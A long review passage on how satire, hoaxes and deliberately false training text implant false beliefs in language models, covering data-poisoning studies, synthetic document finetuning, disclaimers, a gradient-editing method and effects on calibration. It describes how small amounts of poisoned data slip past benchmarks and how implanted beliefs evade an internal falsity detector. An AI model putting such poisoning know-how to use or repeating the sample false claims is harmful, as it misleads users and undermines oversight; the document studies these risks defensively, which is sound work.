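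Some satire is plausible. Ben Black's claim that Cwmbran has the most roundabouts per square kilometre was a joke, but the claim gives a model little indication that it is false. Even a blatantly false claim can do harm if a model repeats it to users who ask a direct question and don't challenge the answer.

Jokes in the details of a document may offer less protection than jokes in its main claim. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous, fictional but believable, or absent, and this made no difference to belief. If that holds for sillier names, thanking a professor at Starfleet Academy would not do much to stop a model from learning about bixonimania. (Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken belief on some tests, though it also made the documents more generic.)

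The original Llama model rated many of the synthetic documents as highly artificial when asked, but training on them still changed its beliefs. Even an explicit disclaimer weakened belief only in the egregious claims. A model that scores well on a satire detection test could therefore still be misled by satire in its training data.

### False answers and later decisions

A model can give a false answer every time and still make mostly correct decisions. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Each false capital appeared in 1,000 statements made from a few repeated sentence templates. A control version of each model received extra true statements instead.

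The direct test compared how readily a model completed a sentence with the false capital $\tilde o$ and with the true one $o$:

$$r = \frac{e^{\bar L(\tilde o)}}{e^{\bar L(o)} + e^{\bar L(\tilde o)}}$$

where $\bar L$ is the average log probability per token. A model fails when $r$ is above 0.5. After the false training, the eight models failed in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

Tian and Rizoiu then used the same models in a guessing game. A fixed rule picks one of eight city cards as a country's capital, based only on the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. Here are the results for six of the models.

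| Model | Direct test, false capital preferred | Game, false capital picked (control → false training) | Game, true capital picked (control → false training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
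| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

In all eight models, training on false documents raised the share of games in which the rule picked the false capital, by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. It also caused other mistakes, because a mixture of true and false answers can point to a third city. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, only 10.3 of which came from picking the false capital.

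The design of the game explains part of the gap. Any two cards call for different answers to four of the seven questions, so the false capital generally beats the true one only if at least three of those four answers favour it. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single answer favoured the false capital in 42.4% of games after false training and in about 28% after true training. If the four answers were independent, the chance of at least three favouring it would be

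$$4p^3(1-p) + p^4$$

which is 21% for $p = 0.424$ and 7% for $p = 0.28$. These figures are close to the 21.3% and 6.9% in the table, though the calculation ignores ties and the other six cards. So the game hides some of the damage. Still, a single answer shifted by only about 14 points, while the direct test favoured the false capital every time.

The repetitive training text may explain much of the rest. Slocum and colleagues found that training on paraphrases of one description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much worse for estimates and other indirect tests. A hoax that many sites copy almost word for word might therefore change what a model says about the subject more than how it reasons about it. The false capitals also contradict very well-known facts, which should make the belief brittle.

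The training sometimes did harm even when the model still answered the direct question correctly. In runs with 500 false statements, Qwen2.5-0.5B still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the rule switched from the true capital to the false one. The false statements had moved the model most of the way towards the wrong answer, though it still ranked the true capital first.

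Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair Qwen models by training them on the true statements. When false statements had replaced the true ones in the earlier training, the repaired models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the rule picked it in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than chance. The models rarely led the rule to the false capital, so they had not kept the old belief. They seem to have lost the ability to answer the game's questions at all. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, which is more like the web, accuracy after the repair was 82.7%. This did not differ consistently from the accuracy of control models given the same extra training.

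### Arson arrests that did not happen

Real misinformation usually contains a story as well as a fact. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts reported that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

Tian and Rizoiu trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on data in which 100 passages based on these posts made up 1.76% of the tokens. They gave other copies of the model corrected versions of the passages or neutral text. They then asked each copy for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, and collected 36 answers for each kind of training.

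The models trained on the false posts presented arson arrests as fact in 15 of their 36 answers, compared with 3 for those trained on the corrected posts and 1 for those trained on neutral text. Ten of the 12 questions did not mention arson, and those 10 produced 13 of the 15 false answers. The number of false answers ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12 between training runs.

Only seven of the 15 answers gave the posts' figure of 183. Others said police had arrested 13 or 133 people, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

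In a second experiment, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but used the words "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58.3% of answers. Passages that gave the wrong number, 183, but accurately described the charges led to none. Most of the harm came from the description of what the police had done, which is a problem for anyone who checks training data by looking for wrong figures.

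When the question included the correct distinction between arrests, charges and other legal action, the models trained on false posts no longer claimed arrests in any of their 12 answers. So the belief was fairly weak, but a user who asks for a briefing on the fires normally doesn't supply the facts.

### Medical misinformation in a large collection

The experiments above train models on a high concentration of false text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a much smaller share, replacing 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a widely used public training collection, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that describes the study, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers.

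The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests of medical language models, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the problem. Alber and colleagues caught 91.9% of the harmful content by checking the models' answers against a database of established medical relationships. Like the program that checks DNA sequences in cancer papers, this method relies on an outside record.

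In a collection the size of Olmo 3's, which has 5.9 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 59 million tokens, or about 118,000 documents of the length that Slocum and colleagues used. An organised campaign could perhaps produce that much, but a single hoax would produce far less. If the blog posts, preprints and journal article about bixonimania totalled 20,000 tokens, they would make up about one 3,000th of that amount.

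### One hoax among billions of pages

In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models typically began to believe a false claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and more documents helped when the claim was egregious. Few hoaxes produce thousands of varied documents that agree with one another, and none of these studies shows that one hoax page can change the beliefs of a commercial chatbot.

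In that study, diluting the false documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages did not greatly weaken belief, which suggests that unrelated text does little to protect a model. A false claim's share of the text on its own subject probably matters more than its share of the whole collection, as it did for the false rule in Krestnikov's experiments. For a claim about an eye disease, that would be its share of the pages about that disease.

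By this measure, an invented term such as bixonimania has the same advantage in training as in web search, because at first nothing contradicts it. A model trained before the hoax was exposed might still have learned nothing about the disease, because a handful of pages is a very weak signal. The training data for a later model would also include the many pages that expose the hoax.

The timing also differs. These finetuning experiments add the false text after a model has finished its main training, whereas a hoax in pretraining is scattered among trillions of tokens. Later training might remove the hoax's effect, but the evidence is mixed. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training their Qwen models on text that left out the affected countries, answers with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. In the bushfire experiment, the number 183 became less common, dropping from 22 of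 48 replies to 3, although the models still usually gave a number that was far too high. Both tests involved far less further training than a commercial model receives.

Concentrated finetuning also has side effects that a hoax diluted among other training data might not. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that finetuning a model on a single false fact weakened its ability to tell real things from invented ones. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that true and false statements became harder to separate inside the model.

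The closest real equivalent to these experiments would be a coordinated effort to publish the same plausible claim in many different forms. A paper mill that sold hundreds of papers about the same invented effect could come close, especially in a narrow field with few other papers on the subject. An Onion article that other sites copy word for word is a much poorer match, and deduplication would remove many of the copies.

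Web search could also override what a chatbot learned in training. When Slocum and colleagues gave their finetuned models a simulated search result with the true account, belief in the false claims fell substantially. A search result with the false account similarly shifted the original model, which had never trained on the false documents, toward believing the false claims. For a chatbot that searches the web, the pages it finds may matter more than a hoax in its training data.

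## Does labelling a training document as false or fictional protect the model?

Satire often comes with a label. A site may describe itself as satirical, a newspaper may add a note that its April Fools' story was a prank, and both bixonimania papers state that they are made up. If models learned from such labels, developers could keep jokes and hoaxes in their training data as long as each one had a notice at the top. But written notices have done surprisingly little in the experiments so far, so satire may teach a model false claims even when its label survives copying and text extraction.

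### Reading a label and learning from one

Models handle labels well when the label and the document are both in the prompt. When Slocum and colleagues asked models whether the labelled documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the disclaimers. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models prefer the more credible sources when sources in a prompt contradict each other, even if the models can decline to answer. With labels, most of the models in Gracia's test could tell an original law from its corrected version almost every time.

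In training, the model reads the label long before a user asks anything. By then the label is gone, and it can help only if it changed what the model learned from the document. The penalty for a story with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that follows a label $\ell$ is

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \hat p(x_j \mid \ell, x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$$

Suppose a story labelled as false or fictional claims that the singer Ed Sheeran won an Olympic sprint. A model can predict the story's words better by learning that Sheeran won, or by learning that documents with this label say he won. Both lower the training loss, which has no term favouring the second. The model's answers would differ only when someone asks who won the race without including the label, and this training never includes that case.

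### Disclaimers and role-play

In their work on synthetic document finetuning, Slocum and colleagues tested labels by putting a disclaimer at the top of every generated document. The short version described the text as a synthetic document "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version also summarised the false story and identified the untrue parts. They also tried a label announcing a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

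All of these labels weakened the model's belief in egregious claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. They had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible claims, such as that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane. The labels therefore helped mainly where the model already had good reason to doubt the text. If the same is true of satire, a label might help against advice to eat rocks but not against a false record for roundabouts.

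A different kind of label worked much better. The researchers generated conversations between a user and a chatbot. Each began with the false story, a statement that it was false, and an instruction to pretend it was true. After training the model on these conversations, they asked it ordinary questions without the instruction, and it did not present any of the claims as true.

Neither the conversation format nor the instruction to pretend was enough by itself. A plain disclaimer in similar conversations again weakened only the egregious claims. The instruction to pretend, placed at the top of ordinary documents, prevented belief in the egregious claims and made belief in the others less robust on one of the harder tests, but did not eliminate it. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training on the combination changes how the model plays a role but not its normal answers, though they did not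 measure this inside the model.

Two other teams independently tried something similar to reduce unwanted behaviour, and gave their papers the same title. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, found that adding a single instruction to the training data reduced unwanted side effects of finetuning. The other *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that telling models to misbehave during training made them less sycophantic and less toxic afterwards. The instructions that best elicited the bad behaviour from the original model tended to be best at reducing it after training.

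This may be because a model has less to learn when the instruction already makes the bad answer likely. For instance, if an instruction to pretend raises the probability of "450°F" from 0.01 to 0.5, the penalty for that answer falls from 4.6 to 0.69. But this can't fully explain the results with false claims. The longer disclaimer also described the false story in advance, which should have made the documents easier to predict, but it didn't protect the model from plausible claims.

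### A replication with stronger denials

*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) tested labels on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using some material from an earlier study by Mayne and colleagues, who call the effect "negation neglect". One set of about 10,000 documents claims that Ed Sheeran won the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Another describes an invented dentist in Portland. Penman added smaller sets about 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects. The model had no prior information about these subjects that could contradict the documents, so only a label could identify them as fictional.

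Emphatic denials came before and after each document. One 66-word denial described the scenario as "wholly imaginary from beginning to end". After training, Penman asked the model about each subject without any label and counted the coherent answers that treated the claim as false. A model that invented opening hours for the dentist's practice had accepted the claim, even if it never explicitly said that the dentist was real.

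| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other invented subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without a label | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents wrapped in denials | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| No label, Goggles that mark text as fiction | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| No label, Goggles that mark text as a safety test | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| No label, imitation of labelled answers | 95% | 100% | not tested | not tested |

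The denials made almost no difference. The model rejected the false content in 0% to 22% of its answers, or 9% on average, compared with 15% when the documents had no label at all. (The gap on the dentist is not good evidence that denials make things worse, because the 30% has a margin of error of 20 points.)

The Sheeran result is a little surprising because the claim is outlandish, and Slocum and colleagues found that disclaimers helped with outlandish claims. The 8-billion-parameter model may have learned less about one Olympic race than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model learned about gravity. The experiments also differed in their documents, labels and questions, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

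### Editing the update instead of the text

The last three rows of the table come from methods that leave the documents unlabelled and change what the model learns from them. In ordinary finetuning, software calculates a gradient for each batch of text. The gradient shows how to change each adjustable number in the model to make the text more likely. Penman's program, which he calls Goggles, adds a correction to the gradient before the model changes:

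$$\phi_k = \text{Adam}(\phi_{k-1},\; g_k + \hat r_k)$$

Here $g_k$ is the ordinary gradient at step $k$, $\hat r_k$ is the correction, and Adam is a standard rule for turning gradients into parameter updates. The parameters $\phi$ belong to an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that finetuning adjusts while the original model stays fixed.

Goggles has to learn which corrections to make. Penman trained it as follows.

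1. Language models wrote about 40,000 documents on about 4,000 subjects, which were either false claims about real things or entirely invented, with about ten questions for each subject. Penman also used four of Mayne and colleagues' document sets and kept the Sheeran and dentist sets for the final test.
2. Qwen3-8B answered the questions with the relevant text in its prompt, along with a note that the text was fictional. One answer explained that Crysolene-7, an invented polymer, "does not exist in reality". These became the target answers.
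3. A new adapter trained on the documents without the note, while Goggles corrected its gradients.
4. The software compared the adapter's predictions with the target answers and adjusted Goggles to bring them closer. It made a similar comparison on unrelated questions, where the model was supposed to answer as before.
5. After 700 rounds of this, Penman froze Goggles and used it on documents that had played no part in its training.

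The method uses the model's ability to interpret a label in its prompt. Goggles learns to approximate how the model would have changed if training had taken the label into account.

The method worked well on the new documents. The version that marks text as fiction led the model to reject the false content in 76% to 94% of its answers. The rates were 90% to 99% for another version, in which the target answers attributed the documents to a safety test by the research organisation Redwood Research. Penman's headline figure of 91% appears to combine the two versions, as the fiction version alone averages 88%. Changes in scores on two general tests stayed within the margin of error. The fiction version also changed the model's knowledge of true facts related to the invented subjects barely more than ordinary finetuning did.

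Training Goggles took about 12 hours on 16 H100 chips, and a developer would have to repeat this for each base model, kind of label and adapter design. The simpler method in the last row of the table trains the adapter directly to imitate labelled answers while the adapter learns from the documents. It did at least as well as the fiction version of Goggles on both subjects where Penman tried it, but it needs new questions and target answers for each subject. Penman did not test it on his 74 smaller subjects, which he estimated would have required about 1,000 questions.

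Penman worked alone and tested Goggles on one small model, using adapters rather than full training. The margins of error come from reshuffling the documents for a single trained copy of Goggles, so they don't show how much the results would vary if he trained it again. Qwen3-8B itself graded the answers about the novelists and the other invented subjects. Goggles stops working if the later finetuning uses a lower learning rate (smaller steps) than Goggles was trained with.

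A more basic limitation for satire and fake science is that someone has to decide which documents Goggles should process. In the Sheeran and dentist tests, Penman applied it only to the false documents and trained on the ordinary text as usual. A developer could do this with every page from The Onion's website, but not with a fabricated paper that nobody has detected.

### Why labels might fail

Penman briefly suggests that labels may fail because they contain so few tokens relative to the documents. For example, a 40-token warning before a 500-token story is only 7.4% of the text. If every document has the same warning, the model will soon predict it almost perfectly and learn very little more from it, while it continues to learn about the claim from each new story.

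Length is probably not the main cause, though. Slocum and colleagues' longer disclaimer was no better than the short one at protecting the model from plausible claims, and Penman's denials appeared at both ends of each document. Penman offers the idea only as a guess, and no one seems to have tested it by varying only the label's length.

Another possible cause is that the training never shows the model how to answer when the label is missing. An experiment by Sutradhar and Roger supports this idea. They wanted a model to believe a false fact only when a tag in the prompt stated it. When they trained only on documents that followed such tags, the belief score was at most 0.57 with the tag and at least 0.56 without it. The model had learned the false facts without learning to believe them only when the tag was present. They then added training examples that paired ordinary questions with the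 original model's answers, using no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant one. At a low learning rate, belief without the tag then stayed where it had been before training.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) used a similar contrast to control dangerous knowledge of biology. Its training data included each hazardous question twice, once with a special marker followed by the dangerous answer, and once without the marker, followed by a refusal. The trained model still gave the dangerous answers when the marker was present but refused when it was absent.

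In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues put a meaningless marker before each document and did not train the model to predict the marker. This made the model less likely to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations, but did not greatly weaken its belief in the claim. A label might similarly stop a model from volunteering a joke as fact, but not from giving the false answer when asked.

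None of these experiments tested whether contrasting examples would make an ordinary disclaimer work. A fair test would have to teach the rule on some claims and check it on others, because training on the correct answer about Sheeran would just teach the model who won. Researchers could label documents about 100 false claims as fictional, add correct answers about 50 of them, and then ask about the other 50. If the model rejected those too, it would have learned what the label means.

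### Learning which sources are reliable

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) found that models can learn this kind of rule. They gave famous people meaningless aliases, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz", and finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two kinds of text. Definitions linked an alias to a name, and question-and-answer pairs gave facts about the person, such as that xyz was a queen.

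Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. Definitions always agreed with the answers if they had the first tag and never did if they had the second. For example, a definition with the second tag might identify "abc" as Socrates, while the answers placed abc in modern Britain. The tags had no prior meaning, so the model could learn which one was reliable only from the training data.

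In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions, so the training contained no evidence about which definitions were right. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model still relied more on the definitions with the reliable tag. The effect was small but statistically significant across 20 runs. It first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters, was stronger in larger ones, and disappeared when the tags had been right only half the time.

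The researchers suggest that the first stage changed how the model learns. After that stage, training on a definition with the reliable tag may also improve answers to questions about the person defined, more than training on one with the unreliable tag does. The gradients for definitions and their matching questions pointed in more similar directions when the definitions had the reliable tag. The researchers could not establish why this happens.

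Two of their results are reasons for caution. In one test, the model used definitions with a completely new tag even more than those with the reliable tag, and they could not explain why. They also tried plain "is" and "is not" as the tags, without the first stage of training. The model learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when the test asked directly for the person's name, but not when it asked about facts such as the country where the person lived.

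This result is compatible with Slocum and colleagues' finding that the institutions named in false documents made no difference to belief. The random tags came with clear evidence of which one to trust, whereas the model's only evidence about the institutions in the synthetic documents came from pretraining. The effect of the tags was also small enough that a less sensitive experiment might have missed it.

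In real training data, The Onion's name could act like the unreliable tag, because its stories repeatedly contradict other pages about the same people and events. But the model would need to see the name, and standard pretraining often leaves out the web address. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial data and say that someone still needs to reproduce the effect with text like that used to train real models.

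### Naming a fiction author

The wording of a label may also matter. In an informal 2026 test, which its author described on a web forum, a bare statement that the document was false did little to weaken the model's belief. Two other labels of roughly similar length weakened it significantly more. One attributed the document to a known fiction author, and the other was a statement by a credible expert that the claim was false. The author's explanation was that such wording is closer to models' original training data, in which novels have authors and experts dispute claims, but few documents begin with a statement that they are false.

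Labelling a document as false or fictional could plausibly protect the model, but the evidence is weak. In one discussion, a reader pointed out that a model trained on a single false claim may simply learn to disbelieve that claim without learning to pay attention to labels. One participant accepted that this and differences in phrasing largely explained why denials had appeared to work. A better test would use many claims, including some that the label doesn't specifically mention. It would also attribute some true documents to fiction authors to see whether the model starts to doubt those too.

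### Why models don't report novels as fact

Chatbots don't normally tell people that Hogwarts is a real school, which is surprising if labels do so little to protect models from learning false beliefs from fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) points out how much novels have contributed to language models, which have been trained on them since the first GPT model. Most sentences in a novel have no label, and many are written as plain statements of fact.

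Sutradhar and Roger measured how well a model distinguishes real things from fictional ones, using a test from *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026). They asked the model whether something was real or fictional and compared the probabilities of the two words. Some of the fictional things were famous, such as Hogwarts, and others were newly invented, such as the Ondari River. Before any finetuning, Qwen3-8B could tell both kinds from real things. Finetuning on a single false fact damaged this ability, while training on many false facts, each stated in a tag before the document, preserved most of it.

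Nobody seems to have established where that sense comes from, but pretraining differs from the labelling experiments in several ways that could explain it. The most important may be that pretraining data also includes text about famous novels. Reviews, encyclopedia articles and interviews describe Harry Potter as a character and J. K. Rowling as his creator. A model that treated Hogwarts as a real school would predict those pages badly, so training pushes it towards treating Hogwarts as fictional. In the Sheeran experiment, no other documents discussed the story as fiction.

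Novels also look different from factual writing. They have dialogue, scenes and characters' thoughts, and a model can use these features to predict what comes next without encoding the events as facts. *Generative AI & Fictionality* compared two small models trained on 2 billion words each, one on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia and novels. The second model learned to predict the language of character, but proper names were among the words it predicted worst. This would be consistent with a model learning more from novels about how people talk and behave than about who exists, though the comparison did not test factual beliefs. The synthetic documents, by contrast, imitate news articles, textbooks and encyclopedia entries, which usually state facts.

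The order of training may matter too, because pretraining mixes novels with other text from the start. To separate these explanations, researchers could invent a story and add it to the pretraining data of several small models. One model would get the story as a novel, another as news reports, and others would get the same texts plus reviews that describe the story as fiction.

By these criteria, satire is riskier than a novel. An Onion article imitates a news report and usually names real people and places. The advice to eat rocks became famous enough for many other pages to explain the joke, but most satirical articles get no reviews or encyclopedia entries.

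## Does false training text make a model's confidence less reliable?

A false answer does less harm if the chatbot expresses doubt. A user who reads that bixonimania might be a real disease, but that the chatbot isn't sure, has a reason to check. False training text could therefore do harm by making a model wrong more often, and also by making its confidence a worse guide to when it is wrong.

### Measuring confidence

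A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

The Brier score measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth. If the model gives claim $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being true, and $y_i$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, then over $N$ claims

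$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A model that gives bixonimania a 90% probability of being real scores $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and one that gives it 10% scores 0.01.

A model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. If claims of some kind are true with probability $\eta$ and the model states $q$, its expected score is $\eta(1-q)^2 + (1-\eta)q^2$, which is lowest, and therefore best, at $q = \eta$. *ConfTuner* (2025) proves a similar result for confidence expressed in words, and uses the score to train models to state their confidence honestly.

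Many studies instead report the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into $M$ bins by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin $B_m$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

*CALIBER* (2026) warns that expected calibration error (ECE) can mislead. A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score would be 0.24.

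### Three kinds of damage

Suppose we ask a model about 50 true claims and 50 invented ones, before and after training it on false text. Here are some made-up results.

| Model | Probability given to true claims | Probability given to invented claims | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Wrong but unsure | 95% | 60% | 0.18 |
| Wrong and confident | 95% | 95% | 0.45 |
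| Suspicious of true claims | 30% | 5% | 0.25 |

The overall score doesn't show whether a model is gullible or suspicious. The suspicious model scores between the two gullible ones, even though it never accepts a hoax. It would also be as unhelpful with genuine papers as the AI reviewers that flagged most of them. A study therefore has to report results for true and invented claims separately.

### Belief in invented things

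Sutradhar and Roger's test of whether a model can tell real things from fictional ones is the closest thing to a direct measurement. They paired each of 24 invented things with a real one of the same type, such as the invented mineral orrenite with olivine. The table gives the average probability that Qwen3-8B assigned to "real" rather than "fictional".

| Asked about | Original model | Finetuned on one false fact | Trained on many tagged facts |
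|---|---|---|---|
| Real things | 94.6% | 96.3% | 95.8% |
| Invented things | 0.8% | 34.3% | 11.6% |

The middle column averages 25 models, each finetuned on about 10,000 documents about a different false fact. After finetuning, the models assigned a much higher probability that invented things they hadn't been trained on were real, and no lower probability that real things were. Their Brier score on the invented things must have risen from at most 0.008 to at least 0.118, because the average of the squared probabilities can't be larger than the average probability or smaller than its square. Scores on three standard tests of ability stayed within the margin of error.

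An average of 34% could mean that the models were unsure about every invented thing or certain about a third of them, so we can't tell how confident they were when they were wrong. The test also used one small model and one type of question.

### An internal sign of falsity

Sutradhar and Roger trained models on tagged facts so that safety researchers could make a model believe, for instance, that nobody is testing it, and see how it behaves. They trained their main model on documents about roughly 1,000 facts, then put new false facts in the tag in its prompt. In a separate series of training runs, the model used a new fact without mentioning the tag on 9% of simple questions before training and 86% after training on 10,000 facts.

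A model might go along with a fact while still representing it as false, so the researchers also looked at its activations. Their method takes the activations $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and applies a fitted linear map $J_\ell$ that converts them to the form the final layer produces. The model's own output step then turns the result into a ranking of tokens. The falsity readout is the average number of falsity words among the top ten:

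$$R = \frac{1}{|L|\,|T|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\sum_{t \in T}\big|\,\text{Top}_{10}(J_\ell h_{\ell,t}) \cap F\,\big|$$

$F$ is a list of 50 English and Chinese terms such as "wrong" and "mistaken", $L$ is a set of middle layers, and $T$ is the set of positions. The readout is a count between 0 and 10, not a probability. These are the readings from just after each model had read the fact in its prompt:

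| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity readout |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Finetuned on one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Finetuned on one false fact | Other false facts | 0.324 |
| Trained on many tagged facts | New false fact | 0.013 |
| Trained on many tagged facts | True | 0.010 |

In the original model, about one falsity word appeared for every two positions checked when the fact was false, and almost none when it was true. Finetuning on one false fact removed this signal for that fact and weakened it for other false facts. The weakening would fit with the finetuned models' greater belief in invented things, but the two averages may not cover the same facts.

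The researchers also had a simulated user ask each model whether the false fact was accurate and then object twice, citing authoritative references the second time. The original model still asserted the fact at the end of 0.6% of conversations, and the model trained on many tagged facts did so in 47%. This rose to 55% after further training that rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the tag. The models finetuned on a single fact still asserted it more often than either version of that model, much as Slocum and colleagues' models kept asserting their implanted beliefs when challenged.

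Finetuning might have changed the activations so much that the original map no longer worked. To check, Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new map for each trained model and got the same results. In a less reassuring check, they put ordinary false statements in the prompt without a tag. The readout was 1.74 for the original model but only 0.31 to 0.34 for the models trained on tagged facts. This training may have reduced doubt about false statements in general, or the doubt may no longer have appeared as these particular words.

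### What a detector would miss

A company could monitor a signal like this and warn the user whenever a chatbot asserts something that it represents as false. This might catch a model that repeats a falsehood because its prompt says so. But it would probably miss a hoax that the model had absorbed in training, because the readout for such a claim looks the same as for a true one. The detector would fail on exactly the claims where the user most needs a warning. (A hoax that appears on only a few pages would probably remove less of the signal than 10,000 documents did.)

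The readout may also be a poor guide to how firmly a model believes something. In the model trained on many tagged facts, the readout did not predict which false facts the model would give up under challenge. A fact that the model never held on to had a higher reading than one it did hold on to in 47% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. After the further training, the figure was 79%.

The training may leave other traces, like those that Slocum and colleagues' stricter probes detected, but a developer would need examples of implanted claims to train such probes. A developer could also check claims with an older version of the model, trained before the suspect text entered the data. The original Qwen3-8B gave invented things almost no chance of being real, so it might well do the same for bixonimania. But it might equally give a low chance to a real disease that doctors discovered after its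 training.

### Training on unfamiliar facts

No study seems to have measured calibration before and after training on satire or fabricated papers. The most similar experiments used unfamiliar true facts or short false statements.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) finetuned Google's PaLM 2-S on question-and-answer pairs. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts. The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones, and training on unknown facts did little harm if it stopped early. When the dataset contained only unknown facts, the model's accuracy on facts it had previously known very well was 95.6% if training stopped early, but 55.8% after 50 passes through the data.

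A possible reason is that a newly learned answer becomes more probable even in irrelevant contexts, a finding described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025).

Gekhman and colleagues measured accuracy, not confidence, and deliberately avoided false facts because they might have different effects. In one experiment, they replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the dataset was unknown and training was stopped early, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. Wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% of all questions, but correct answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%.

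Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, found that finetuning on unfamiliar facts improved calibration. When they finetuned Llama 3 8B on science questions it could already answer, its accuracy stopped rising after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept growing. Its average confidence ended up above 85% for both right and wrong answers. When they used unfamiliar questions, accuracy and confidence rose together.

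Wang and colleagues' finding probably doesn't apply to hoaxes. The answers in their experiment were true, so learning them made the model more accurate as well as more confident. Learning a false answer would also raise the model's confidence, but it would make the model less accurate.

### Training on false statements

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, comes closer to the question. He changed 1,000 facts in Qwen2.5-7B to false ones and tested it on 174 facts he had not touched. Each question came with a passage, and the model had to choose between the passage's answer and the one it remembered. Its confidence was the size of

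$$M = \log P(\text{passage's answer}) - \log P(\text{remembered answer})$$

whichever way it chose. After the edits, the error rate among the most confident quarter of its choices rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. The finetuned version's score on a standard knowledge test did not change at all.

The type of damage depended on the editing method. Finetuning made the model less likely to follow passages, even when they contained a genuine update, while a direct editing method made it more likely to follow them uncritically. Anand also mentions a 2025 finding that editing leaves models underconfident about the edited facts, so a model edited with a false fact would express it with too little confidence.

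Random changes of the same size did almost no harm, so something specific to the edits caused the damage. But Anand did not test 1,000 new true facts, so the experiment can't show that falsehood was the cause. *Layer of Truth* (2025) could help answer this, because it varies the share of false statements in the training text from 10% to 100% and tracks whether the model prefers the true or the false version.

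Testing whether false text makes confidence less reliable requires a comparison with a model trained on true text, because ordinary training also affects confidence. According to *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), the training that turns a base model into a chatbot raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of Mistral-Nemo-12B from 0.017 to 0.264. Across five model families, the number of confident errors on the same 22,267 questions grew 10-fold to 35-fold. If researchers compared a base model with a chatbot that had also been trained on hoaxes, they could wrongly attribute the whole increase to the hoaxes.

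The result can also depend on how researchers measure confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared 12 measures on six models and three datasets and found that the best-calibrated measure could change with the number of passes through the training data.

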